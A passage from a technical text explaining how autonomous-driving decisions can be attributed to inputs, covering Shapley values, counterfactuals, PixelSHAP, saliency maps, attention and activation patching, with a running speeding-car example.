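A passenger would learn that 10 of the 19 km/h came from the fast traffic, 6 from the hidden sign and 3 from the tailgater. In the simulator, removing the tailgater reduces the 19 km/h to 12, a drop of 7 km/h, so the tailgater's 3 km/h share is not how much slower the car would have driven without the tailgater.

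The engineer could report that figure directly. Removing one factor at a time lowers the speed by 15 km/h for F, 7 for T and 9 for S. Each number gives the passenger a correct account of what would have happened without that factor. But the numbers cannot be shares of the 19 km/h, because they add up to 31. Speed that arises only when factors combine is counted once for each of those factors.

Removing one factor at a time can also miss a cause. If a car stops at a junction with two red lights, and either would have been enough to stop it, removing one light changes nothing, so both score zero. Shapley values average the effect of adding each light over every possible order. Each light gets half the credit because it comes first in half of the orders, and only the first light added changes the decision.

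Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values and LIME together in SHAP. They considered every method whose explanation is a sum with one term per feature, and proved that only Shapley values have three properties at once:

- The terms add up to the model's output, counting a constant for the output when no features are known.
- A feature missing from the input gets no credit.
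- If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its credit does not fall.

LIME also produces a sum of this kind, but Lundberg and Lee point out that its weights are a heuristic choice and generally do not give Shapley values. Their Kernel SHAP keeps LIME's fitting procedure and replaces the weights. A variant with *k* of the *n* features present gets the weight

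$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

The formula gives infinite weight to the variant with no features and the variant with all of them, so the sum has to match the model's output exactly for both. In the speeding example, the other six variants each get a weight of one third, and the fit returns 10, 3 and 6.

Exact Shapley values require far more computation as the number of factors grows. Three factors have eight combinations, but 20 have more than a million. Kernel SHAP reduces the computation by sampling combinations. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train one model to estimate what a policy would do with some features unknown, and another to predict the Shapley values for any situation. This avoids repeating the calculation for each decision, but the explanation comes from a learned model that has errors of its own.

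### Searching for a different outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argue that people can contest a decision, or get a better one next time, without learning how the model works. They need to know what would have had to be different. To find out, the researchers search for an altered input *x′* that produces a desired output *y′* while staying close to the original input *x*:

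$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x'), \qquad d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the search increases λ until the output is close enough. The second term, *d*, penalises changes to the input. It divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much that feature usually varies. This makes a change in speed comparable with a change in distance. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, so the explanation often fits in one sentence.

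Suppose the passenger wants to know what would have kept the car less than 5 km/h above the limit. The car would still have been 12 km/h over without the tailgater and 10 km/h over with the sign visible. Only slower traffic would have been enough, reducing the excess to 4 km/h. The explanation would be, "If the surrounding traffic had been slower, the car would have been less than 5 km/h over the limit."

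This answer is correct and easy to remember, but it leaves out the hidden sign, which the engineer probably most needs to know about. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on, so a feature it leaves unchanged may still have affected the decision.

The answer also depends on which outcome the passenger asks about. If the passenger had asked what would have kept the excess to 12 km/h or less, removing any one of the three factors would have been enough. When several changes would work, Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals and choosing them to suit the person. An engineer can do something about the sign, for instance by giving the planner a map of speed limits, but nobody at the company can slow down the traffic.

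The method treats features as independent, but in traffic they rarely are. If the surrounding cars had been slower, the tailgater might have backed off or come closer. Wachter and colleagues accept this simplification because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to a lay audience. The sentence given to the passenger therefore describes how the planner would respond to an altered scene, which is not necessarily what would have happened on the road.

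### When is a feature absent?

An engineer can delete a tailgater from a simulation more easily than the speed of the car ahead, because the planner needs some number for that speed. Whoever produces the explanation has to decide what the model would do without that information, and that choice can change the explanation even when the car's behaviour stays the same.

Beechey and colleagues demonstrate this with a car at a road junction. Their framework is for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. A sign at the junction shows the direction of the car's destination (right) and the distance (10 miles), and the car turns right. They imagine two versions of the car. Car A follows the direction if it can see it, and otherwise chooses at random. Car B turns right if it sees either the direction or the distance, and otherwise chooses at random.

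| | Chance of turning right: both visible | Direction only | Distance only | Neither | Shapley value of direction | Shapley value of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Car A** | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Car B** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In car A, the direction raises the chance of turning right by 0.5 whether it comes before or after the distance, so it gets all the credit. In car B, whichever piece of information comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so they share the credit equally. Both cars always turn right when the whole sign is visible, so someone who had only watched them pass complete signs could not tell them apart.

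One common way to represent a missing feature is to replace it with a fixed placeholder, such as a zero or a grey patch. Beechey and colleagues object that a model will not necessarily process the placeholder as missing information unless it was trained to do so. Retraining the model without the feature does not solve the problem either, because the new model may behave differently for other reasons.

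They prefer to average what the policy does over all situations that match the known features, weighting each situation by how often the car encounters it. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with a similar conditional average, but many versions of SHAP use a simpler marginal average, which fills in the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones.

The choice between a conditional and a marginal average matters when features are correlated. For example, a planner might use the deceleration of the car ahead but ignore its brake lights. A conditional average gives the brake lights some credit, since they usually come on when the car slows. A marginal average correctly gives them none, but computing it requires running the planner on scenes that rarely happen, such as a car braking hard with its lights off. The marginal average is more helpful to an engineer who wants to know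 which inputs the planner uses, provided the planner behaves sensibly in such unusual scenes.

### Removing objects from a camera image

A camera image has too many pixels for a useful explanation to list each one. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) proposes PixelSHAP, a method that calculates Shapley values for whole objects. It works on vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. One program detects the objects and another traces their outlines. PixelSHAP then hides different combinations of objects and puts the same question to the model each time. It measures how similar each answer is to the original one by converting both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.

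If the mask used to hide a cyclist follows the outline exactly, the model may still recognise the cyclist from the silhouette. A rectangular mask covers the silhouette but may also cover part of a car next to the cyclist. Goldshmidt therefore masks the rectangle and then restores any pixels that belong to other objects.

To test the method, Goldshmidt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a question about each of a set of everyday photographs and name the object needed to answer it. PixelSHAP ranked that object first 61% of the time when explaining GPT-4o's answers, and 67% of the time for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Picking the object nearest the centre of the image succeeded 37% of the time. These results are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness, because the test treats the object a model ought to use as the correct one. If a model got its answer from something else, a faithful explanation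 would count as a mistake.

*Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (2025) adapts PixelSHAP to driving, using 250 road images and human-written questions. A scene with 10 to 15 objects typically takes 100 to 300 model runs and 30 to 60 seconds. That is fast enough for an engineer reviewing a drive, but too slow to explain a lane change as it happens.

Goldshmidt saves time by first removing one object at a time. In earlier work on text, scores from this shortcut had a 92% correlation with exact Shapley values. But scores can correlate closely and still differ greatly in size. In the speeding example, the single-removal scores (15, 7 and 9) have a correlation of 0.98 with the Shapley values (10, 3 and 6), yet the tailgater's score of 7 is more than twice its Shapley value of 3. The shortcut is therefore safer for ranking objects than for measuring how much each one contributed.

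For a planner, the output to explain is the trajectory. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, studied Alpamayo 1, a driving VLA from Nvidia, using 210 front-camera images recorded in Boston and Singapore. They removed 3,062 objects one at a time, and an image generator filled each gap with plausible background. For each object, they calculated the average distance between the trajectories planned with and without it:

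$$\mathrm{AD}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \bar{p}^{\,\text{without}}_t-\bar{p}^{\,\text{with}}_t\right\rVert$$

The model produces several possible trajectories for each image, so $\bar{p}_t$ is their average position at time step *t*, and *T* is the number of steps. Removing a bus moved the trajectory by 0.66 metres on average, a traffic light by 0.48 metres and a car by 0.35 metres. Red lights had about three times as much effect as green ones. These averages are reassuring, but the results for some scenes are strange, including one where a tennis racket had the most influence.

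Counterfactual methods for images start from a different decision, such as stopping instead of driving on, and search for an image that would produce it. A search that can alter any pixel tends to find faint noise that flips the decision but means nothing to a person. STEEX (2022) and OCTET (2023), two methods applied to driving scenes, instead search through the settings of an image generator. STEEX keeps the layout of the scene and changes how parts of it look, while OCTET can also move objects. An engineer might see the same street with a different traffic light, or with a van further from the lane. The generator makes the results more realistic, but the search can only reveal the effects of things the generator can vary. If the generator cannot vary glare on the lens, the search will miss a driving network's reaction to it.

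### Unrealistic scenes and unstable answers

All these methods rely on altered scenes, which is a weakness because a model may react to the alteration itself. For example, if a grey rectangle masks a pedestrian, the model might treat the rectangle as an obstacle and still brake. Wachter and colleagues met a similar problem when they searched for counterfactuals in data on law students. With a poorly chosen distance measure, the search changed one student's grade average from 3.7 to −1.6. It also gave fractional and negative values to race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1. They corrected the grades by scaling the distances, and the race values by allowing only 0 and 1. A driving scene needs many more such rules, for example that cars do not overlap and that shadows match the objects casting them.

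The generated backgrounds in the Alpamayo study are meant to avoid this problem and should do so better than grey boxes. But Panda and colleagues also blanked out every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image. The patch of road where a cyclist had been may look natural, but the input as a whole does not, so the results may not carry over to the model in normal use.

The same study found that explanations can change even when the scene stays the same. Alpamayo 1 generates its trajectories partly at random, so the researchers ran the test three times with different random seeds. Only 39.7% of the objects that ranked among the three most influential in their scene stayed in the top three, and 5.7% of all objects kept exactly the same rank. A passenger who asked twice why the car had slowed might hear about a pedestrian the first time and a parked truck the second.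 Panda and colleagues conclude that the patterns for classes of objects are reliable but the rankings of individual objects are not.

The model seems to combine cues from several objects. A person on a crossing and two red lights all give the car a reason to stop, so removing any one of them may have little effect, and random variation then determines how the objects rank. Averaging over more runs would reduce this variation. If the leading objects still scored about the same, the accurate explanation would be that several objects mattered and none stood out.

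LIME has a similar weakness. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting LIME's simple model involves several sources of uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues had described the method as fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives distant variants little weight. Taking more samples reduces that noise, but it does not determine how close a variant must be to count. In the speeding example, changing that distance alone moved the tailgater's coefficient from 2.8 to 7.

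Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. The tailgater's 3 km/h is its average contribution over all orders, and its 7 km/h is the effect of removing it from this scene, so both are correct. But an explanation that shows only "tailgater: 3" or "tailgater: 7" leaves the passenger to guess which effect was measured.

### Can an attribution predict what the car would do?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large class of methods, we cannot in general infer from a positive score that increasing the feature would raise the output, or from a score of zero that the feature makes no difference. People often make both inferences. The class includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method that uses a network's gradients.

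The proof applies to methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of reference cases. A method is linear if, when a model adds together a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

These properties are not enough, as a planner with a single input shows. Suppose its excess speed depends only on the speed of the surrounding traffic. The excess is 10 km/h now and averages 4 km/h over the reference cases, so completeness fixes the score for traffic speed at 10 − 4 = 6. Because the score only compares the current scene with that average, it would be 6 whether slightly faster traffic made the planner speed up, slow down or stay at the same speed.

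Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features. They imagine someone who looks only at the scores and has to decide which of two behaviours a model has, such as speeding up or slowing down as a feature increases. For any rule the person might use,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the rule's worst-case rate of correctly recognising models with one behaviour, and sensitivity is its worst-case rate for models with the other. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 on both, and no way of interpreting the scores can guarantee a better trade-off. The theorem assumes that the model could be any function from a rich family, a condition that ordinary neural networks meet, and that some reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood in question.

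Defenders of these methods can argue that this is a worst case and that the methods may work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested such networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because they describe the model near the case in question, but every method was close to guessing on images. However, the image tests scored individual pixels, so they are weaker evidence against methods that score whole objects.

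A better defence is that Shapley values are meant to divide up a total, not to predict the effect of a change. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other division has the properties they chose. This is a fair reply if the passenger wants to know how much of the 19 km/h to attribute to each factor, but it doesn't help them know what the car will do next time. A planner that always added 10 km/h for fast traffic, 3 for a tailgater and 6 for a hidden sign would have the same Shapley values as the one in the example, but removing the tailgater would slow it by 3 km/h instead of 7.

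*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. But it also proves a positive result for scores given to groups of features. This supports scoring objects rather than pixels, although it does not establish that the objects people see in a street are the groups a driving network uses.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a planner responds at all to small changes in one feature. If the output can change by at most *L* for each unit of change in the feature, then *n* runs at random values within a distance δ will detect an effect of size ε with probability of at least

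$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

When *L* = 1 and a 5% change in the feature has a 1% effect on the output, five runs are enough to detect the effect 92% of the time. Testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 runs to reach a detection rate of about 90%. An engineer with a simulator could do that many runs for one disputed manoeuvre, but not for every decision on a journey.

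## What does looking inside the model add to the explanation of one decision?

An engineer who can only feed a planner altered scenes may need thousands of runs to explain one manoeuvre. With access to the network's internals, the engineer can get a first answer by running the network once and then calculating backwards through its layers, which gives the gradient of the output with respect to every pixel of a camera image. Developers already use this backward calculation to train the network, and it takes only about as long as a few ordinary runs.

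### Gradients and integrated gradients

A plain gradient map of a steering network *f* shows the size of $\partial f/\partial x_i$ for each pixel $x_i$. In a lane-keeping image, a bright spot marks a pixel where a slight change in brightness would turn the wheel noticeably. An engineer would hope to see such spots along the lane markings. The maps often look like noise, however, according to the survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022). A variant called SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps for many slightly altered copies of the image.

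A gradient can also be zero for an input that caused the decision. At the junction with two red lights, either light is enough to stop the car. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the brightness of the lights, from 0 to 1, and suppose the planner's braking is the smaller of 1 and $x_1+x_2$. With both lights on, dimming one slightly doesn't change the braking, so both gradients are zero.

Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, avoids this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input *x′* to the real input *x*:

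$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

If the baseline has both lights off, they brighten together as α goes from 0 to 1. Braking rises until both are at half brightness and then stays at its maximum. The gradient of braking with respect to each light's brightness is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each light scores 0.5, which is also its Shapley value. The scores always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, which here is 1.

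The baseline for camera images is often a black image. A pixel that is already black has $x_i-x'_i=0$, so it scores zero even if it affects the network's output. In a lane-keeping image, white lane markings can score highly, but the blackest parts of a dark car ahead cannot. An engineer who wants to know why the planner slowed behind that car needs a different baseline.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM marks regions instead of single pixels. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that shows where in the image one learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents* (2021) applies it to road video, to find the regions that led a network to predict a crash:

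$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{UV}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(u,v)},\qquad \text{map}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_kA_k\Bigr)$$

Here *y* is the output to explain and $A_k$ is the *k*th feature map, with *U* × *V* cells. The weight $\alpha_k$ is how much strengthening pattern *k* changes the output, on average. The method adds up the weighted maps. ReLU then sets negative values to zero, so only regions that support the output remain. Finally, the method stretches the result to the size of the image.

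Suppose *y* is a planner's score for moving into the left lane. The Grad-CAM map might highlight a stopped van ahead, but it would not show a cyclist in the left lane, because the cyclist counts against the move. To see the cyclist's influence, the engineer would need a second map for the score for staying in lane. Grad-CAM also cannot separate very small objects close together, because the last layer has a much lower resolution than the image.

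The original paper, *Grad-CAM* (2016), reports that its maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. In driving, *PRIMEDrive-CoT* (2025) lays Grad-CAM maps over images from several cameras and finds that they highlight vehicles ahead, pedestrians and obstacles at junctions. It concludes that the model's outputs are grounded in meaningful interactions. The maps are plausible because they highlight objects a person would hope to see, but showing that they are faithful to the model requires a test that changes the objects or the network.

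### VisualBackProp and PilotNet

Nvidia's engineers ran such a test on PilotNet, an early steering network. PilotNet had learned from recordings of human drivers to produce a steering command from front camera images. Five convolutional layers extracted features from the images, and three more layers turned these features into the command.

Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, described a way to show which parts of the image mattered to a network of this kind. It uses the activations from an ordinary run and no gradients:

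1. Average all the feature maps in each convolutional layer, which leaves one map per layer.
2. Enlarge the deepest map to the size of the map from the layer before it.
3. Multiply the two maps cell by cell.
4. Enlarge the result, multiply it by the map from the next earlier layer, and repeat until it is as large as the image.
5. Rescale the values to between 0 and 1.

An image region stays bright in the map only if every layer responded to it. Computing a map took 2.0 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough to do while the car is driving. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that gave very similar maps, took 24.6 milliseconds.

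*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) shows what the maps highlighted as PilotNet kept its lane. In one image, the map highlighted the lane lines and the bases of other cars but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a street without markings, it highlighted the parked cars along the street, and on another road, the grass at the edge. The maps also helped find faults. When a test network made a large steering error in a sharp turn, the map showed that the network was relying on a poor visual cue.

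To check that the highlighted regions controlled the steering, the engineers shifted only those regions sideways in 200 images. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image. It changed much less when they shifted only the background. This is good evidence that the maps highlighted the right parts of the road, but weaker evidence for the exact outlines, because the engineers first widened each region by 30 pixels.

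A bright car in the map is one that the network responded to, but the map does not show which way that car affected the steering, a limitation that this test could not reveal. VisualBackProp estimates how much each pixel contributes to the last convolutional layer, and none of its five steps uses the steering command or the three layers that compute it. The map would therefore be the same whether those layers turned the features into a left turn, a right turn or no turn.

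Other maps highlight a feature without showing why the network responds to it. *Deep Steering* (2017) applied VisualBackProp to a different steering network, and the resulting maps highlighted lane markings, nearby vehicles and, in one image, the silhouette of a valley. The silhouette might help the network anticipate a bend, or the network's response to it might reflect a quirk of the roads in the training data.

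### Kim and Canny's attention model

Some networks contain weights that look like a ready-made explanation. In a network with attention, each part of the input receives a weight before the network combines the parts. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a steering network that divided each image into a grid of 10 by 20 locations. The weight of location *i* at time *t* was

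$$\alpha_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(e_{t,i})}{\sum_j\exp(e_{t,j})}$$

where $e_{t,i}$ is a score that the network computes from the features at that location and its memory of earlier frames. The weights add up to 1. Because the network multiplies each location's features by their weight, features with a weight near zero can hardly affect the steering.

However, a high weight does not guarantee an effect on the steering prediction. Kim and Canny observed that the network gave weight to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand, and later layers could then ignore them. The researchers therefore grouped the highly weighted areas into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time, and checked whether the steering predictions got worse. In two sets of driving video, 62% and 58% of the blobs were spurious, and they removed these from the map.

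Some of those blobs may have mattered after all. If a lane has clear markings on both sides, the network may steer well with either one, so hiding them one at a time would make both look irrelevant. The two red lights pose the same problem.

Attention did not make the steering less accurate. Kim and Canny trained three versions of the network to spread their attention more or less widely. On one dataset, the average test error of these versions was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, compared with 2.54 degrees without attention. The three versions steered about equally well, but their attention maps looked different.

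### Do attention weights explain anything?

Researchers who study language models argued over this question in 2019. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that if attention weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the output. Jain and Wallace tested networks that process text, such as film reviews and medical records.

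The weights agreed only weakly with gradients, averaging 0.37 for film reviews on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Jain and Wallace also searched for very different weights that left the output almost unchanged, and often found them. One network gave a review a strongly negative score and put most weight on the word "waste". When they moved the weight to "was", the score stayed the same. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the score.

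Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, although a network computes its weights with parts that it trained together with everything else. They also held that attention offers *an* explanation and need not offer the only one. They proposed four tests:

- **Equal weights.** They forced the network to weight all words equally. On two news datasets this barely reduced performance, so those datasets could not settle whether attention explains anything.
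- **Different starting points.** They trained the same network eight times from random starting values, to see how much attention varies without any interference.
- **A simpler model.** They gave the weights to a model that reads each word in isolation. On diabetes records it scored 0.75 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.50 with weights from an adversarial network, and 0.40 with equal weights.
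- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole network to copy the original's predictions while using different attention. It succeeded, though its weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

The third test shows that the original weights carry information about which words matter. The fourth supports Jain and Wallace. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that it should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the only faithful explanation, and they were also convinced by the evidence that attention agrees only weakly with gradients. The two pairs still disagree mainly about whether an explanation has to be the only one that fits.

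None of these experiments involved driving, but one of Jain and Wallace's arguments also applies to it. They suspected that the attention weights were misleading because the network had mixed information from neighbouring words before applying them. A steering network also mixes information from neighbouring parts of an image, so a high weight on one patch of road may reflect something beside it. It makes sense to treat an attention map as a list of places that may have influenced the decision and test each one, as Kim and Canny did.

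An attention map that agrees with tests of the network may still not be useful to people. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) chose tasks where attention agreed with measured importance, and found in experiments with people that the maps did not work as explanations.

### Maps that barely change when the network does

A saliency map that reflects what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether this holds for several methods on image classifiers. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random values, layer by layer, starting from the output. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

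Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two failed methods hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training. In a road image, an edge detector would trace the lane markings, kerbs and cars, which people also expect a good explanation to highlight.

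The integrated gradients scores changed sign unpredictably as the researchers randomised the network, but a map of their sizes still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken the randomised network's map for a real explanation.

The main experiments did not include VisualBackProp, but we can predict part of its result from the algorithm. Randomising PilotNet's last three layers would make its steering useless but leave the VisualBackProp map unchanged.

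*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the outcome of the original test depends on the task. If an image contains only one object, even a random network's map may highlight it, since there is little else to highlight. The study therefore used images with several objects and trained networks to identify different ones. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that each network had learned to use, so failing the original test does not prove that a method is useless. A fair test of a driving network would need scenes with several prominent objects, only some of which should affect the steering.

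Even a heat map that passes these tests shows only which pixels influenced the decision, not why they mattered. If the map of a lane change highlights a parked van, the planner may have treated the van as an obstacle, allowed for a door opening, or used it to judge where the road ends. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) similarly notes, in discussing Kim and Canny's model, that a heat map may not satisfy the engineer developing the system. Some influences, such as lighting and weather, have no location in the image, and *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) points out that these are hard to show on a heat map.

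### Changing an internal state

Activation patching goes further by changing something inside the network and checking whether the action changes. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives causal tracing as another name for it. The procedure needs two inputs that differ in one respect, for example the same junction with a red light and with a green one. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) calls them the clean and the corrupted input, and measures the effect of layer $\ell$ as

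$$\mathrm{effect}(\ell)=M\bigl(a_\ell\leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}\bigr)-M\bigl(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\bigr)$$

*M* is a number that summarises the output, such as the planned travel distance over the next five seconds. Suppose this distance is 0 metres when the light is red and 40 metres when it is green. The engineer saves the activations from the red-light run, then reruns the green-light image, replacing the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones. If the planned distance falls to 10 metres, the effect is 10 − 40 = −30 metres, which means those activations carried most of the information that makes the planner stop.

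Each measurement takes another run. The driving VLA Alpamayo 1 has a language model with 36 layers that processes a sequence of 3,006 tokens (small pieces of image or text). Patching every layer at every token would take more than 108,000 runs for one scene. Motzkus and Bernhard reduce the cost with attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each internal unit from its gradient:

$$\text{estimated effect of unit } i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i-\bar z_i)$$

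Here $z_i$ is the unit's activation in this scene and $\bar z_i$ is its average over many scenes. One backward pass gives the estimate for every unit, and the researchers then patch only the strongest candidates. Like any gradient-based estimate, it can miss a unit whose effect has levelled off.

Their work also shows why activation alone is a poor guide. In one scene, a unit that responds to yellow markings at left turns was highly active, but it counted against the planner's choice to go straight. A method based only on activations would have highlighted the markings without showing that the unit counted against that choice.

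Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, tested whether internal features that respond to a hazard also make the car brake. They built a planner that uses one front camera, and separated its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. They edited images to turn green lights red or to add stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. Then they strengthened each of those features directly and measured the planned braking.

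The change in braking had the expected direction 61% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the effect. The researchers describe the response and the effect as positively aligned but acknowledge that some features that respond to the image have no clear effect on braking. An engineer who sees a feature respond to a stop sign therefore has little reason to assume that it makes the car stop. The researchers also tested the planner only on recorded scenes, where its decisions could not affect what happened next.

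*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) extends patching to sequences of actions. In models that control robots, it replaces the activations at every time step of one episode with those from another episode. The method would suit a lane change, which takes several seconds and many successive decisions.

A patching result may hold only while the rest of the network is unchanged. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proposes checking this by remeasuring one component's effect after changing an earlier component. In a well-studied circuit of the small language model GPT-2, the effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. That is reassuring for this circuit, but a planner's response to a red light could easily depend on whether it has also detected a car ahead, so engineers would have to repeat the check on driving models.

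### Tracing a missing object through a driving VLA

In a July 2026 study, Panda and colleagues removed objects from road images and measured how far Alpamayo 1's trajectory moved. They also examined what changed inside the model, because some of the trajectory results were hard to explain from outside. The model sometimes responded more to a pedestrian who had already crossed than to one stepping into its path. Removing an object brought the model's best trajectory closer to the human driver's about half the time (49.3%), as would be expected if the direction of the change were random.

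In Alpamayo 1, a vision encoder turns the camera image into tokens, the language model processes them, and the trajectory expert generates the trajectory. For each pair of images, one with an object and one without it, the researchers compared the activations at each layer. They measured the difference as 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is 0 when two sets of activations point in the same direction.

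Removing an object made almost no difference through the first 15 layers of the language model. By the last layer, the difference had grown to about 0.06 for buses and 0.02 for trucks but stayed near zero for cars and bicycles. At the last token before the trajectory expert takes over, the median difference was only 0.0002.

The researchers then sorted the removals by whether the change at the handoff, and the change in the trajectory's accuracy, were above or below the median:

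| | Accuracy changed less than the median | Accuracy changed more than the median |
|---|---|---|
| **Handoff changed more than the median** | Decoupled: 16.9% | Coupled: 33.0% |
| **Handoff changed less than the median** | Transparent: 33.1% | Silent: 16.9% |

Panda and colleagues treat these as four ways an object's influence can travel through the model. The percentages contain less information than they seem to, because splitting both measures at the median puts half the cases in each row and each column. The coupled and transparent shares therefore have to be nearly equal, as do the other two. The finding is that the two measures agree in about two-thirds of cases, when chance would give half.

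In the silent cases, the trajectory changed although the handoff barely did. The researchers infer that some influence bypasses the handoff token and that the trajectory expert greatly amplifies small differences. They report median amplification of 47 to 106 times, depending on object type, and more than 1,000 times in some silent cases. Some of this apparent amplification may be noise, because the model generates trajectories partly at random and dividing by a near-zero change in the handoff inflates the ratio.

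The study discusses activation patching but reports no patching results, and it acknowledges that comparing activations cannot identify which computations caused a change. Patching could test the study's explanation of the silent cases. An engineer would copy the handoff activations from the run with the object into the run without it. If the trajectory did not move back toward the one from the run with the object, the object must have influenced the trajectory by another route.

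Panda and colleagues also tried the logit lens, a tool from language-model research that translates internal activations into words. Its output showed no consistent trace of the removed objects, and the word "bus" sometimes became more likely after the bus was removed. They conclude that the model does not represent objects as words. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but the model could still store an object's identity in a form that the logit lens cannot decode.

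### What access gains and what it costs

The clearest gain from looking inside the model is speed. VisualBackProp takes milliseconds to explain an image, whereas PixelSHAP typically takes up to a minute. The two methods were timed on different networks and computers, but the gap is wide enough to matter for explaining decisions during a drive.

Looking inside the model can also rule out an explanation. Motzkus and Bernhard examined iPad, an end-to-end planner, and found no measurable gradient from its output to the backward-facing camera. Removing that camera's images also did not change the internal units they studied. If a car with this planner changed lanes, the explanation "to avoid the vehicle behind" could not be faithful if it relied on that camera, even if it sounded plausible to the passengers.

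The main drawback of looking inside the model is that someone has to provide the network. Panda and colleagues could study Alpamayo 1 because Nvidia released it openly. An outside investigator of a commercial car depends on the manufacturer for the network and for enough technical detail to run it. If the manufacturer runs the analysis instead, the investigator has to trust its choice of method, baseline and scenes.

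Methods that use a network's internals also depend on its architecture. VisualBackProp and Grad-CAM need convolutional layers, and the architecture can distort a method's results. When Motzkus and Bernhard traced the decisions of another planner, GTRS, back to the camera image, GTRS's convolutional layers produced high scores in the centre of the image that could hide the real signal. The road ahead usually appears in the centre of a lane-keeping image, so an engineer could easily mistake this artefact for a sensible explanation.

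## How can a driving policy be explained as a whole?

An engineer who can explain a hundred individual lane changes may still be unable to predict when the car will make the next one. A global explanation must summarise a planner's behaviour across a vast number of situations in a form a person can read. It therefore always leaves something out, which may include the very behaviour people are asking about.

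### Averaging Shapley values

The simplest global explanation reuses local ones. An engineer calculates the Shapley value $\phi_i^{(s)}$ of feature *i* in each of *n* scenes and averages the values, either with their signs or without them:

$$\text{mean effect}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\phi_i^{(s)},\qquad \text{mean absolute effect}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_i^{(s)}\bigr|$$

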